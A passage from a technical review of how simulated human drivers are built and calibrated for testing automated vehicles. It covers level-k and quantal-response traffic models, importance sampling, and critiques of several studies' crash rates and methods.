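In one example, the road ahead of a level-2 driver clears while another car is slightly in front in the next lane. The level-2 driver holds its speed in case the other car moves over, whereas a level-1 driver would accelerate.

### Two controllers in mixed traffic

The first controller tested uses a leader–follower game based on early work by Yoo and Langari. It scores each action by the clear distance ahead and the room behind, then picks the action with the best worst-case result, given what the two cars behind might do. The second uses a decision tree to compare all 49 sequences of two actions. It has the same reward as the simulated drivers and assumes every other car keeps its lane and speed. Both controllers originally chose only lanes, so Li and colleagues added braking and acceleration.

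Neither controller had any violations among level-0 drivers, which is unsurprising because these drivers keep to their lanes, much as the decision tree assumes.

The next simulations used a mix of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, with 10,000 runs of 200 seconds at each traffic density. Both controllers now had many violations. The decision tree had fewer than the leader–follower controller and drove faster, but it needed more computing time. With 20 cars on the road, the decision tree had a violation in 31.8% of runs.

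Two situations caused many of the violations. In one, the test car moves left to overtake another car just as that car moves left to get around something further ahead. In the other, the test car enters the middle lane from the right while another car enters it from the left.

The simulator makes both situations harder to escape than on a road, because a car keeps a constant speed during a lane change and always completes it. If the test car is closing at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 10 metres before either driver can brake. De Roodt noted that real drivers often abandon a lane change at this point.

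Violations rose and then fell as traffic density increased. Conflicts are rare when there are few cars, and in very dense traffic everyone drives slowly and mostly stays in lane. Testing at only one density could therefore miss the density at which violations are most frequent.

Li and colleagues also used the traffic to tune the decision tree. They varied the weight on the first action relative to the second, and the size of the area around the car in which another vehicle triggers cautious driving. With 20 cars, the safest combination still ended in a violation in 27.5% of runs, down from 31.8%. If both figures come from 10,000 runs, the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

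### Whose fault were the violations?

Two cars in the same lane violate each other's zones when their centres are less than 6 metres apart, which leaves less than about 1.5 metres between the bumpers of ordinary cars. This is not a crash, but at highway speed it would count as a near-crash by most standards.

Even so, the rate is implausibly high. At 31.8% per 200 seconds, the test car has a violation about every nine minutes, or every 9 to 14 kilometres. The American drivers in the 100-Car study had one crash or near-crash about every 3,800 kilometres. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of roughly 300. The controller was very poor, the traffic was much more dangerous than real traffic, or both.

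Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drivers could have caused some of the violations, but consider this a minor factor because those drivers had low violation rates in a separate test. That test placed a level-1 driver among level-0 drivers and a level-2 driver among level-1 drivers, so each faced the traffic it had trained in. The test does not show how they perform in mixed traffic, where most of their expectations about other drivers are wrong.

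A level-1 driver has only encountered traffic in which nobody else changes lanes. In the mix, 60% of drivers are level-1, but 90% of drivers can change lanes, as can the test car. When the test car and a level-1 driver head for the same space, each wrongly assumes the other will stay in its lane. A fairer benchmark would put a level-1 or level-2 driver in the test car's place, in the same mix, and count its violations. If that driver also had violations in 30% of runs, as the test car did, they would be mostly due to the traffic.

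The mix came from a laboratory study of coordination games, not from drivers. People may reason quite differently when playing an unfamiliar game for money than when doing something they do every day. Even in the laboratory, few of the beliefs recorded in *S Equilibrium* matched level-k predictions.

The level-0 rule should be examined at least as closely as the percentages. Sarkar and colleagues conclude from two large sets of junction recordings that a rich collection of level-0 rules can account for most of the driving. A realistic mix might therefore contain far more than 10% level-0 drivers, following better rules than the one used here.

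The comparison between the two kinds of traffic is more reliable than the violation rates because its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact mix of drivers. A controller that relies on other vehicles staying in lane can pass every test in which they do, so those tests won't reveal the weakness.

### Cautious and aggressive drivers at junctions

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to junctions without traffic lights. Its level-0 driver plans one second ahead and treats all other cars as stationary, so it drives as if they will wait. This makes level-0 drivers aggressive, level-1 drivers cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive again, the same alternation as in the table above. Two level-1 drivers sometimes got stuck waiting for each other and two level-2 drivers sometimes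 collided, while a level-1 and a level-2 driver usually resolved the conflict.

The researchers tested two controllers on a simulated part of Los Angeles with four junctions, running 2,000 simulations for each setting. One controller estimates each driver's level from their recent actions and responds accordingly. The other always yields to any car on a conflicting path within a set distance.

The adaptive controller did better overall, but the test favoured it. The controller correctly assumed that every other driver was level-1 or level-2 and had the same reward function and planning horizon as it did. Real drivers would not fit these assumptions as closely.

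The results for the simpler controller are more useful to a tester. Among cautious level-1 drivers, a yielding distance of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well because those drivers gave way to a pushy car. Among level-2 drivers, or an even mix of the two, the same setting caused many collisions. Distances of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in all three kinds of traffic. A developer who tuned the controller only in cautious traffic could therefore have chosen a dangerous setting. Testing with several mixes of drivers avoided this without requiring anyone to know the true mix.

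Yielding more did not always make the automated car safer. In one run, the rule-based car stopped inside a roundabout to yield to a car that was still some distance away. A level-2 driver to its left had expected it to keep going and crashed into it.

Tian and colleagues compared their simulated drivers with recordings of 56 encounters at one T-junction. The simulated drivers closely reproduced two selected encounters and, like real drivers, changed their average speed with the number of cars present. They were slower than real drivers, partly because the model caps speed at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The comparison is too small to establish what share of drivers reason at each level.

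Drivers with a fixed level also cannot learn from what they see. *Act to Reason* (2021) lets simulated drivers choose their level from moment to moment, which reduced collisions significantly. Some of the violations in the 2016 test may therefore come from drivers who kept expecting the same behaviour from the other car, whatever it did. *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) also relaxes the model, by allowing levels between whole numbers.

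### Attempts to calibrate the levels

Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, compared level-k drivers with NGSIM recordings of 2,168 drivers on US Highway 101 and 1,835 on Interstate 80. For each situation that a driver had met at least three times, they tested whether the driver's actions could plausibly have come from the model. The table gives the average share of situations in which the test did not reject the model.

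| Simulated drivers | US 101 | Interstate 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, seeing exact distances and speeds | 77% | 72% |
| Level-k, seeing only coarse categories | 40% | 46% |
| Choosing actions at random | 34% | 15% |

The coarse categories "close", "nominal" and "far" resemble those of the 2016 simulator. On US 101, modelled drivers using them did little better than random choice. Those with exact information did much better, which suggests that the categories discard too much information.

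The 77% is still generous, because the test has less power to reject a wrong model when a driver has met a situation only a few times. Even a model that chooses at random passes a third of the time on US 101. When Albaba and Yildiz required five visits instead of three, the top scores fell to 73% and 64%. They also did not fit their drivers to the recordings, so the comparison does not measure the mix of levels.

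Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, came closer to measuring one. They estimate each driver's level and payoffs together, using a version of level-k in which drivers choose by the logit rule. The program starts with all levels equally likely, and after each recorded action it raises the probability of the levels that predicted that action and lowers the others.

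In the example from the start of this section, with λ = 1, a level-1 lane changer pulls out 2% of the time and a level-2 one 78% of the time. If the two levels are equally likely at first, seeing the driver pull out once raises the probability of level 2 to 98%. This assumes that the payoffs are known. A level-1 driver who hardly minded being refused would also pull out often, so wrong payoffs can lead to a wrong estimate of the driver's level, just as they can for λ.

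Tian, Tomizuka and Sun report that their method explained real driving better than one that assigns leader and follower roles in advance. Levels estimated this way for a large sample of lane changes could replace the laboratory percentages.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) addresses the belief behind the most typical failure. In its simulated example, two cars head for the same lane, and each driver wrongly believes the other is going elsewhere. Estimating only what each driver wants cannot explain their behaviour, but a method that also estimates what each thinks the other wants can identify the mistaken belief. This method can settle on a wrong explanation at first. In the example, one estimate became correct only after the second car had started to change lanes.

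In *CHARMS*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) present the most developed level-k traffic for highways. They trained level-2 drivers in eight styles, from competitive to altruistic and with more weight on either speed or safety, then adjusted them to imitate drivers in the highD recordings. They drew the mix of styles from a Poisson and a binomial distribution. Economists use the Poisson distribution in similar models to describe how many steps people think ahead, but here it sets how much drivers care about others. All the background drivers reason at level 2, so the recordings affect how they act but do not determine the mix of reasoning levels.

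Wang and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with four other kinds by putting a test car in each for 1,800 runs of 20 seconds. The car came within three seconds of a collision only in theirs. They treat this as a sign that their scenarios are more complex, but careless simulated drivers would also produce it. When one of their drivers replaced the test car among simple rule-following traffic, it collided in 0.4% of runs. At its average speed, that is about one collision every 150 kilometres. Albaba and Yildiz put the American average at two crashes per million miles, or one every 800,000 kilometres.

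The new traffic resembled highD more closely than the alternatives did, both in its speeds and in the gaps drivers left when changing lanes. But the model had learned to imitate driving from highD, so a comparison with recordings from another road would be a stronger check.

### Testing current driving systems

The test car in that study followed the Intelligent Driver Model, not a modern driving system. No published test seems to have put a current system among level-k drivers whose levels were estimated from real traffic. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular simulators mostly surround the test vehicle with rule-following drivers or replayed recordings.

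*LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) tests automated vehicles among other kinds of imperfect driver. It uses a language model to write a driving style for each background driver, based on personality, physical condition and attention. These simulated drivers share the road with the automated vehicle in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator.

*ReWAM* (2026) describes an automated driving system that itself uses level-k reasoning. It predicts other road users' behaviour with a few reasoning steps, because solving for an equilibrium would take too long in real time. Testing such a system in level-k traffic would raise the same problem as with the adaptive controller at junctions, since the simulated drivers would behave largely as the system predicts.

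Automated vehicles also interact with one another, and their assumptions may conflict. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a test in which two small laboratory cars meet at an intersection, both in the role of leader. Each controller is designed to go first and let the other car respond, so the pair resembles two level-2 drivers.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for such conflicts. In its opening example, an automated car avoids a pre-programmed vehicle, but when both cars are automated and their starting points and destinations are unchanged, they collide because each keeps reacting to the other. The search program, EVITA, runs several copies of the same driving software together. It counts an interaction whenever a car changes its planned path and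 another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign is the likely cause. It then alters the starting positions, speeds and destinations to produce more interactions of more kinds with as few cars as possible.

The program EVITA tested FrenetiX, an open-source planner, on highways and suburban roads, and Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, on a city street in California. With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 types, while an earlier program that searches directly for collisions and traffic violations found 30 of 4 types. The types differ in where the cars hit each other, at what speed and at what angle. With FrenetiX, the collisions mostly came from failed overtaking, at impact speeds of around 10 to 20 km/h.

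Both programs test several automated cars at once, so the comparison does not measure how many of these collisions a conventional test with one automated car would have missed. The number of collisions also does not indicate how often they would happen on a road, because EVITA searches for interactions whether or not they are likely. Every car runs the same software, so the results show how that software interacts with copies of itself, not with human drivers.

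## How can tests concentrate on plausible dangerous mistakes?

Crashes are so rare that nearly all runs of ordinary simulated traffic are uneventful. Liu and Feng describe this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024). *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) reports that American drivers covered about 850,000 kilometres for each police-reported crash in 2013. Estimating the crash rate of an equally safe automated vehicle to within about 20% would take roughly a hundred crashes, or 85 million kilometres of simulated driving.

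Testers can instead program the background drivers to cause crashes. Such adversarial traffic exposes failures quickly, but its drivers behave in ways people almost never do. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two adversarial methods with reconstructions of real crashes. In the last four seconds before impact, real drivers braked harder and harder, while the adversarial cars mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. If an automated vehicle fails to avoid a crash with such a driver, the test may not have revealed a fault worth fixing.

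A fitted choice model offers a compromise because it gives each mistake a probability. In QRE, for example, even a bad action has some chance of happening. With importance sampling, testers can make bad actions far more common than they really are, then correct the results using the model's probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose the automated car is the lane changer, and a calibrated model gives the follower a probability of 0.02 of refusing to yield. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the follower would refuse only about 20 times. The tester therefore makes it refuse in half the runs and gives each run a weight:

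> weight = probability in the model / probability in the test

A run with a refusal has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and a run in which the follower yields has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 30 of the 1,000 runs end in a crash, all after refusals, the estimated crash rate is

> 30 × 0.04 / 1,000 = 0.0012

or about one crash in 830 lane changes. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.03, which is 25 times too high.

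In ordinary traffic, 1,000 runs would produce 1.2 crashes on average, with a 30% chance of producing none. Matching the precision of the weighted test would take about 26,000 ordinary runs.

The saving depends on knowing which mistakes are dangerous. A single crash in a run where the follower yielded would have a weight of 1.96, more than the other 30 crashes combined, and would raise the estimate from 0.0012 to about 0.0032. An estimate can therefore look precise only because no such crash has happened yet.

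### An error in the 0.02

The true crash rate is 0.0024 if the follower refuses 4% of the time, but 0.0006 if it refuses 1% of the time. More runs cannot correct an error in the assumed refusal rate, because they only give a more precise estimate of how often a refusal leads to a crash.

Small probabilities are hard to estimate from recordings. If followers refuse to yield 2% of the time, a recording of 400 encounters would contain about eight refusals, which is compatible with true rates from about 0.9% to 3.9%. A QRE model can also use the other encounters, but then its λ, the parameter for how strongly choice follows payoff, has to be accurate. A refusal probability of 2% means that λ times the payoff advantage of yielding is 3.9. If the true λ is 10% lower, followers refuse 2.9% of the time. If it is 20% lower, they refuse 4.2% of the time, which more than doubles the crash rate.

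Comparing the crash rates of two versions of the automated car is more reliable than estimating either rate alone. If both versions crash only after refusals, the factor of 0.02 multiplies both rates equally, so their ratio is right even when 0.02 is wrong.

### From single cut-ins to continuous traffic

Zhao and colleagues introduced importance sampling to lane-change tests. They started with records of 403,581 lane changes in front of instrumented cars in Michigan and kept the 173,692 in which the car behind was closing in. They used these to fit distributions for the lane changer's speed, the gap and the time to collision. They then skewed the distributions towards short gaps and short times to collision, simulated a batch of lane changes, and used the ones that ended badly to choose a better skew for the next batch.

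The automated car under test followed the car changing lanes and had adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Estimating its crash rate took about 6,500 kilometres of simulated driving instead of 76 million. Much of that saving came from leaving out the roughly 12 kilometres of driving between lane changes. For near misses, for which Zhao and colleagues report both counts, the number of simulated lane changes fell from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. In their simulations, the car changing lanes held a constant speed and never reacted to the car behind.

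Longer encounters are harder to test because the weights multiply. Suppose altering one choice means the test needs 5% more runs for the same precision. Altering five choices then requires 28% more runs, and altering all 320 choices made by four drivers over 80 time steps requires about six million times as many runs as altering none.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by altering very few choices. Their background drivers normally draw a manoeuvre each second from the frequencies in Michigan highway recordings. The options are a lane change to either side and 31 levels of acceleration. At each step, the program also calculates, for every nearby vehicle,

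> criticality = how often people do this here × chance that it causes a crash

and alters only the vehicle with the highest total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver has a 0.001 chance of cutting in, which would cause a crash one time in ten, and a 0.01 chance of braking hard, which would cause a crash one time in 500. The criticalities are 0.0001 and 0.00002, so the cut-in accounts for five sixths of the total. If the driver chooses by natural frequency half the time and in proportion to criticality the other half, it cuts in with a probability of about 0.42, and the cut-in's weight is 0.001/0.42 = 0.0024. The main difference from purely adversarial traffic is that a manoeuvre people never make has a criticality of zero, however dangerous it would be.

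The program cannot predict how the automated car will respond, so it estimates the chance of a crash using the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL as stand-ins for the car. A poor stand-in makes the test slower but does not bias the result, because every manoeuvre possible in natural traffic remains possible in the test.

Feng and colleagues tested two simple automated drivers on 400-metre stretches of simulated highway, altering fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. One driver, trained by trial and error, crashed in 4.6% of tests. After weighting, this came to one crash per 2.5 million kilometres, so each simulated crash counted on average for about 3.5 millionths of a crash. The method needed about 6,000 times fewer runs than ordinary simulation for this driver and about 500 times fewer for the other.

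"Unbiased" here means the result agrees with the simulated natural traffic, which may itself be wrong. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout where the simulated distances between vehicles differ from the real ones, so the crash rate is too low. Unrecorded mistakes are another problem. The highway data contained about 14,000 lane changes, so a mistake made once in a million lane changes is probably missing and gets a probability of zero. QRE would give it a small positive probability, but that number would come from the payoff formula, not from observation.

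Mistakes also last, but Feng and colleagues' simulated drivers draw a new manoeuvre every second, with no memory of whether they were paying attention a second ago. If a driver has a 2% chance of overlooking another car each second, independently of the last, the chance of overlooking it for three seconds running is 0.0008%. If a single lapse lasts three seconds, the chance is 2%, which is 2,500 times as high.

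### Tuning mistakes to match real crashes

Some of the same researchers have since simulated drivers whose lapses persist. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each background driver has a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a set time. The researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until simulated crashes match crash records. In each round they may halve or double the probability of an error, assuming that the crashes it causes change in proportion.

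That is the same proportionality as in the worked example, and it holds when one mistake is enough to cause a crash. If a crash requires mistakes by two drivers, doubling each driver's chance of a mistake quadruples the number of crashes. Liu and colleagues accept that proportionality holds only for small changes, so they repeat the procedure several times.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the background drivers on a simulated town course in Michigan crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in the state's crash records. Since the researchers tuned the drivers' errors to crash records, the agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. Different errors could produce the same total. Among human drivers, many short lapses might cause as many crashes as a few long ones, but an automated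 car that reacts quickly would avoid more of the crashes from short lapses.

Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps of the course. They gave it the true positions of other vehicles, so the test covered its decisions but not its sensors. It crashed about once every 530 kilometres, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. At that rate, ordinary simulation would also have found many crashes. One cause was that when Autoware had right of way on a roundabout and another driver was clearly not going to yield, it did not slow down until that driver was in its path.

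The weights behind this crash rate are hard to check because the printed formula for the altered driver's choices multiplies a set of probabilities by 3,000, making them add up to 3,000 instead of 1. The software presumably calculates the probabilities differently.

A separate part of the assessment tests whether the car can handle a type of situation at all, regardless of how common it is. It concentrates on the harder cases and excludes those in which a collision is unavoidable. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases but overreacted in 81% of runs, which could cause a rear-end crash if another car were close behind. For a pass-or-fail test like this, the tester needs to know that a cut-in is plausible but not exactly how often it happens.

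### EvoQRE: quantal response over a whole drive

Feng and colleagues took the probability of each mistake from recorded frequencies. *EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates it from QRE, and extends QRE from a single choice to a continuing drive.

They treat traffic as a Markov game. At each step, every driver observes the situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and everyone's actions together determine the next situation. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward that a driver can expect from taking action a in situation s if everyone then carries on in their usual way, with later rewards counting less. In equilibrium,

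> chance of action a in situation s is proportional to e^(λQ(s, a))

This is the logit rule from the earlier example of the car behind the truck, but with long-run values instead of the payoffs in a table. Drivers must now have correct expectations about everything that may follow, including their own later mistakes.

The values and everyone's driving depend on each other, so a program has to learn both together. EvoQRE trains four drivers at a time inside QCNet, an existing neural network that predicts how traffic develops. Each driver has another network that estimates Q and chooses actions from a mixture of ten bell curves. In each round, the program adjusts the estimates of Q slightly, gives more weight to the curves whose actions have high values, and moves the curves towards better actions.

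The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, where strategies that do better than average spread through a population. A second force, of strength 1/λ, pulls drivers back towards random choice, and the equilibrium is where the two forces balance.

### Does the algorithm reach the equilibrium?

Pham and colleagues present a proof that the average distance from QRE falls at least as fast as log k / k^(1/3), where k is the number of rounds. This bound shrinks slowly, by only a factor of five between a thousand rounds and a million. The proof assumes that the drivers' choices adapt much faster than the estimates of Q. It also assumes weak monotonicity, a condition meant to keep drivers' reactions to one another from destabilising the learning.

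Pham and colleagues do not show that traffic satisfies this condition. The violations they measured near the solution their program had found were small (0.012, against a limit of about 0.05). When they added enough random disturbance to the rewards, the drivers' behaviour cycled without settling. The condition is also local, so it does not rule out other equilibria. The car behind the truck had three at λ = 3, and Pham and colleagues have no rule for choosing among them.

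A more basic problem is that the printed learning rule lacks the pull towards random choice. If two actions' values differ by 1 and λ = 1, the logit rule gives the better action a probability of 73%. The printed rule multiplies the odds of the better action by slightly more than 1 in every round, so its probability eventually passes 73% and approaches 100%. With the published step sizes, the probability would have reached only about 54% after the 200,000 rounds of training.

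Another equation in the paper does include the pull but has a different equilibrium from the logit rule. At λ = 3, the driver would make the mistake 14% of the time, compared with 5% under the logit rule. That difference would nearly triple the crash rate estimated by importance sampling.

The proof does not cover the rule as printed, but the trained drivers were reportedly close to QRE, so the program may use a correct rule that was misprinted in the paper.

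### Calibrating λ by solving the game again

When λ changes, every driver behaves differently, so the values change too. Pham and colleagues therefore solve the game again for each candidate λ (1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 15 and 20). Each solution takes 50,000 rounds. They find which λ makes 10,000 recorded human trajectories most probable, then search more finely around it. The whole procedure takes about 66 hours on a graphics processor.

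On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the best λ averaged 7.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8 between scenarios. It was about 9.1 for highway merging and 5.4 for left turns across oncoming traffic. Pham and colleagues interpret this as drivers being more rational when merging. But they do not state what rewards their drivers receive, so the difference could equally come from the reward formula, as in the earlier models.

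The spread in λ strongly affects how often rare mistakes occur. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 less than another. At the average λ of 7.2, a driver chooses the worse action 2.7% of the time. This rises to 10% at one standard deviation below the average (λ = 4.4) and falls to 0.7% at one standard deviation above it (λ = 10). A tester who used the average λ in every scenario could make the estimated frequency of the same mistake several times too high or too low, depending on the scenario.

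### Low λ, high λ and realism

The simulated drivers hesitated and took poor gaps at λ = 3 but merged almost optimally at λ = 12. Pham and colleagues also counted the scenarios in which two vehicles came within three seconds of a collision. They measured realism by how improbable recorded human actions were under the model, in bits per action, where lower values mean greater realism.

| λ | Scenarios within 3 seconds of a collision | Surprise (bits per action) |
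|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2% | 2.96 |
| 5 | 21.6% | 2.85 |
| 10 | 14.7% | 2.81 |
| 15 | 8.1% | 2.88 |

A tester can make traffic more dangerous by lowering one number. The share of dangerous scenarios varies fourfold in the table, but the realism score hardly changes. A difference of 0.15 bits means one model assigns the typical human action about 11% more probability than the other. A good score therefore does not show that dangerous situations arise as often as they do in real traffic, and Pham and colleagues do not report how often they arose in the human recordings.

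Testers also cannot estimate a crash rate just by lowering λ. They would have to weight each run by how probable it is at the calibrated λ, and these weights would vary enormously because lowering λ affects every choice by every driver. Altering only a few choices at critical moments, as Feng and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

Pham and colleagues suggest modelling distracted drivers with a low λ. This fits poorly because their simulation runs in 0.1-second steps, and a low λ makes a driver erratic from one step to the next rather than inattentive for seconds at a time.

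In the main comparison, EvoQRE scored 2.83 bits. A method that assumes perfectly rational drivers scored 3.44, and VBD, a generative model without game theory, scored 2.87. EvoQRE's advantage over VBD is about as large as the variation between training runs.

EvoQRE's drivers collided in 1.2% of eight-second simulations. Pham and colleagues present this as a safety result and print it in bold as the best, although the method with perfectly rational drivers had a rate of 1.1%. Background traffic should match the human collision rate rather than minimise it. EvoQRE's rate is equivalent to one collision every 11 minutes, or every 44 minutes of driving per car if four cars share the road. The scenarios were unusually interactive, but real drivers still crash thousands of times less often.

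The drivers also scored highest for "social realism", with 0.847 against 0.821 for a level-k model. This score measures how well a standard automated planner drives among the simulated drivers, so a high value could mean that the traffic was easy.

Other researchers need to repeat the comparisons before anyone relies on the rankings. The paper's reference list gives different authors and a different conference for Safe-Sim, one of the rival methods, from those given elsewhere, which raises doubts about how carefully the researchers handled the rival methods.

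### Searching for failures by prompting a simulator

In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) look for dangerous behaviour without modelling rationality. They use ProSim, a promptable neural network trained on Waymo recordings. The tester specifies where a simulated driver should end up, and ProSim generates a human-like way of getting there while reacting to the car under test.

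The search program looks for goals that lead to dangerous situations. After each run, it records how close the two cars came and updates a map of which goals seem dangerous. It then tries a goal that looks dangerous or lies in a part of the map with little data. This method, Bayesian optimisation, suits the problem because a goal is a point on the road, which takes far fewer numbers to describe than a full trajectory.

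The automated car in the test was moving into the right lane, and its planner predicted that the other driver would stay in lane at a constant speed. Mondelli and colleagues ran 75 simulations with the search and 75 with goals spread evenly over the road ahead.

| Starting position of the other car | Collisions, evenly spread goals | Collisions, search |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| Front right | 12% | 35% |
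| Behind | 3% | 21% |

When the other car started in front or to the front right, it braked and the automated car ran into it. When the other car started behind, it overtook and moved into the right lane ahead of the automated car, whose planner ignored vehicles behind it. A driver could plausibly do either of these things, and a developer would want to know about them.

But none of the percentages is a crash rate. The 21% depends on where the search concentrated its runs, and even the 3% relies on the assumption that drivers are equally likely to head for any point on the road. The developer therefore cannot tell which fault to fix first. Suppose one fault appears in 16 runs but requires behaviour seen in one driver in a million, while another appears in two runs and requires behaviour seen in one driver in 500. If each behaviour always leads to a crash, the second fault will cause 2,000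 times as many crashes on the road.

Without probabilities, it is also hard to say whether a new version of the software is safer. A change might remove the first fault and introduce the second, and the search would then report fewer collisions. Zhao and colleagues made the same objection to worst-case tests in 2016. It also applies to tests that produce realistic-looking crashes. Peng and colleagues use records of real crashes to make their simulated drivers brake before impact, and they match the proportions of different crash types, but those proportions do not show how many kilometres are driven per crash.

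The search results could be a first step towards estimating a rate. A researcher could use recordings to estimate how often drivers in each position head for each part of the road, then draw goals from that distribution. They could draw extra goals from the dangerous areas and weight the results to correct for this. The resulting rate would depend on the estimated frequency of rare goals, just as the worked example depends on the 0.02.

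It would also miss mistakes unrelated to where a driver wants to go. Mondelli and colleagues point out that their prompts cannot produce drunk, distracted or panicking drivers, and that simulators trained on recordings are poor at simulating behaviour outside those recordings. They suggest combining such a simulator with explicit models of driver behaviour.

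## How can one tell whether simulated drivers are realistic enough?

A driver model can match recorded traffic closely and still behave unrealistically in a test. The test puts simulated drivers in situations that the recordings don't cover, and the automated vehicle partly creates those situations. Rahmani and colleagues call the ability to simulate drivers realistically in such situations "counterfactual validity under intervention".

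### A close fit, then collisions

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) models traffic as a differential game, in which drivers choose a continuous path and speed instead of picking from a few actions such as "yield". Each driver minimises a cost that builds up over several seconds, and together their plans form a Nash equilibrium. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to work out who goes first and do not claim that real drivers solve games.

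Ten numbers describe each driver:

- a desired speed, and a weight on keeping to it
- weights on smooth steering and smooth acceleration
- weights on ending up at the right position, speed and heading
- a weight on keeping the Intelligent Driver Model's gap to the vehicle ahead
- a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic
- a delay of up to three seconds in perceiving other vehicles

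The delay is the model's main limit on rationality. Drivers choose the best plan without error but respond to what other drivers were doing a moment ago. A further penalty, the same for everyone, discourages cars from touching.

The recordings came from four intersections in Washington, D.C. A search program adjusted each vehicle's ten numbers, solving the game again each time, until the simulated vehicles moved like the recorded ones. The mean position error over 819 vehicles was 1.00 m. SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, had a mean error of 1.46 m after the same kind of calibration.

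But the model used information that a simulator would not have: ten numbers specific to each vehicle, and the place and time at which each recorded trajectory ended. When Khakpour and colleagues supplied only the route and the average numbers for similar drivers, the error on 96 new vehicles was 7.42 m, or more than two seconds of driving at the average recorded speed of 3.2 m/s. Most of the error was in timing, partly because the recordings do not include the traffic-light phases.

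The game still predicted better than the other models, including two variants with the same kinds of cost. In one variant, each driver treats the others' movements as fixed, and in the second, the drivers minimise their combined cost. When fitted to the recordings, the game and these two variants had errors that differed by at most 0.05 m. For vehicles left out of the fitting, the game's prediction error was 7.45 m, against 7.78 m and 7.77 m for the variants. Its advantage over the fixed-movement variant was 0.47 m for vehicles with others nearby and only 0.07 m for the rest.

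This is close to the comparison missing from research on discretionary lane changes, because it varies how drivers reason about each other while keeping the form of the payoffs the same. The results favour mutual anticipation, at least at intersections. The three versions fitted the data almost equally well, and differed clearly only in their predictions.

### The weights that the recordings could not determine

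Khakpour and colleagues then varied each number across its whole range to see how much the position error changed. For the conflict weight, which ran from 10 to 1,000, the median change was 0.06 m. The formula explains why:

> conflict cost = (weight / 6) × sum of e^(−d²/18)

Here d is the predicted distance in metres between two vehicles, and the sum covers predictions for 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds ahead. Each exponential is 0.61 at 3 metres and 0.01 at 9 metres. In the recordings, crossing vehicles typically had predicted distances of 9 to 13 metres, so the weight multiplied a sum close to zero. The recordings also provided little information about the steering weight, because the lane fixes the path.

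Both weights can matter a great deal in a simulator. Khakpour and colleagues took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and created 93 tight conflicts by shifting one vehicle in time, so that both were due at the same point within two seconds of each other. The simulated drivers reacted to each other and replanned every half-second.

| Setting, the same for every vehicle | Conflicts ending in a collision | Median smallest gap |
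|---|---|---|
| Conflict weight 10 | 48% | −0.15 m (overlap) |
| Conflict weight 100 | 43% | 0.39 m |
| Conflict weight 316 | 28% | 0.93 m |
| Conflict weight 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 m |
| Conflict weight 1,000, steering weight 100 | 12% | 2.36 m |
| The same, with a much stiffer penalty for contact | 0% | 2.18 m |

The 43% comes from giving every vehicle a conflict weight of 100, so it is not quite the calibrated model's own rate. With conflict weights at the calibrated averages, 28% to 35% of the conflicts ended in a collision, depending on the steering weight. Setting both weights by hand lowered that share to 12%. The error in predicted position only fell from 7.45 m to 7.29 m, so a researcher who looked only at that error would hardly have noticed the difference.

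These collisions result from how the model penalises contact, not from human error. Khakpour and colleagues set the perception delay to zero in these runs because an average delay had not helped predict the behaviour of new drivers. The simulated drivers therefore saw everything without delay and looked for the best plan. They collided because the penalty for contact had an upper limit, and close to impact, braking scored worse than colliding. An automated vehicle tested among them would have to cope with these artificial crashes.

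The stiffer penalty removes the collisions but does not necessarily make the traffic more realistic. The recordings contain no conflicts this tight, so we cannot tell from them whether 43%, 12% or 0% is closest to the truth. Khakpour and colleagues recommend setting such weights from safety and comfort targets. That is sensible for many simulations, but it means the tester chooses how dangerous the background traffic is, and any crash rate from the test depends on that choice.

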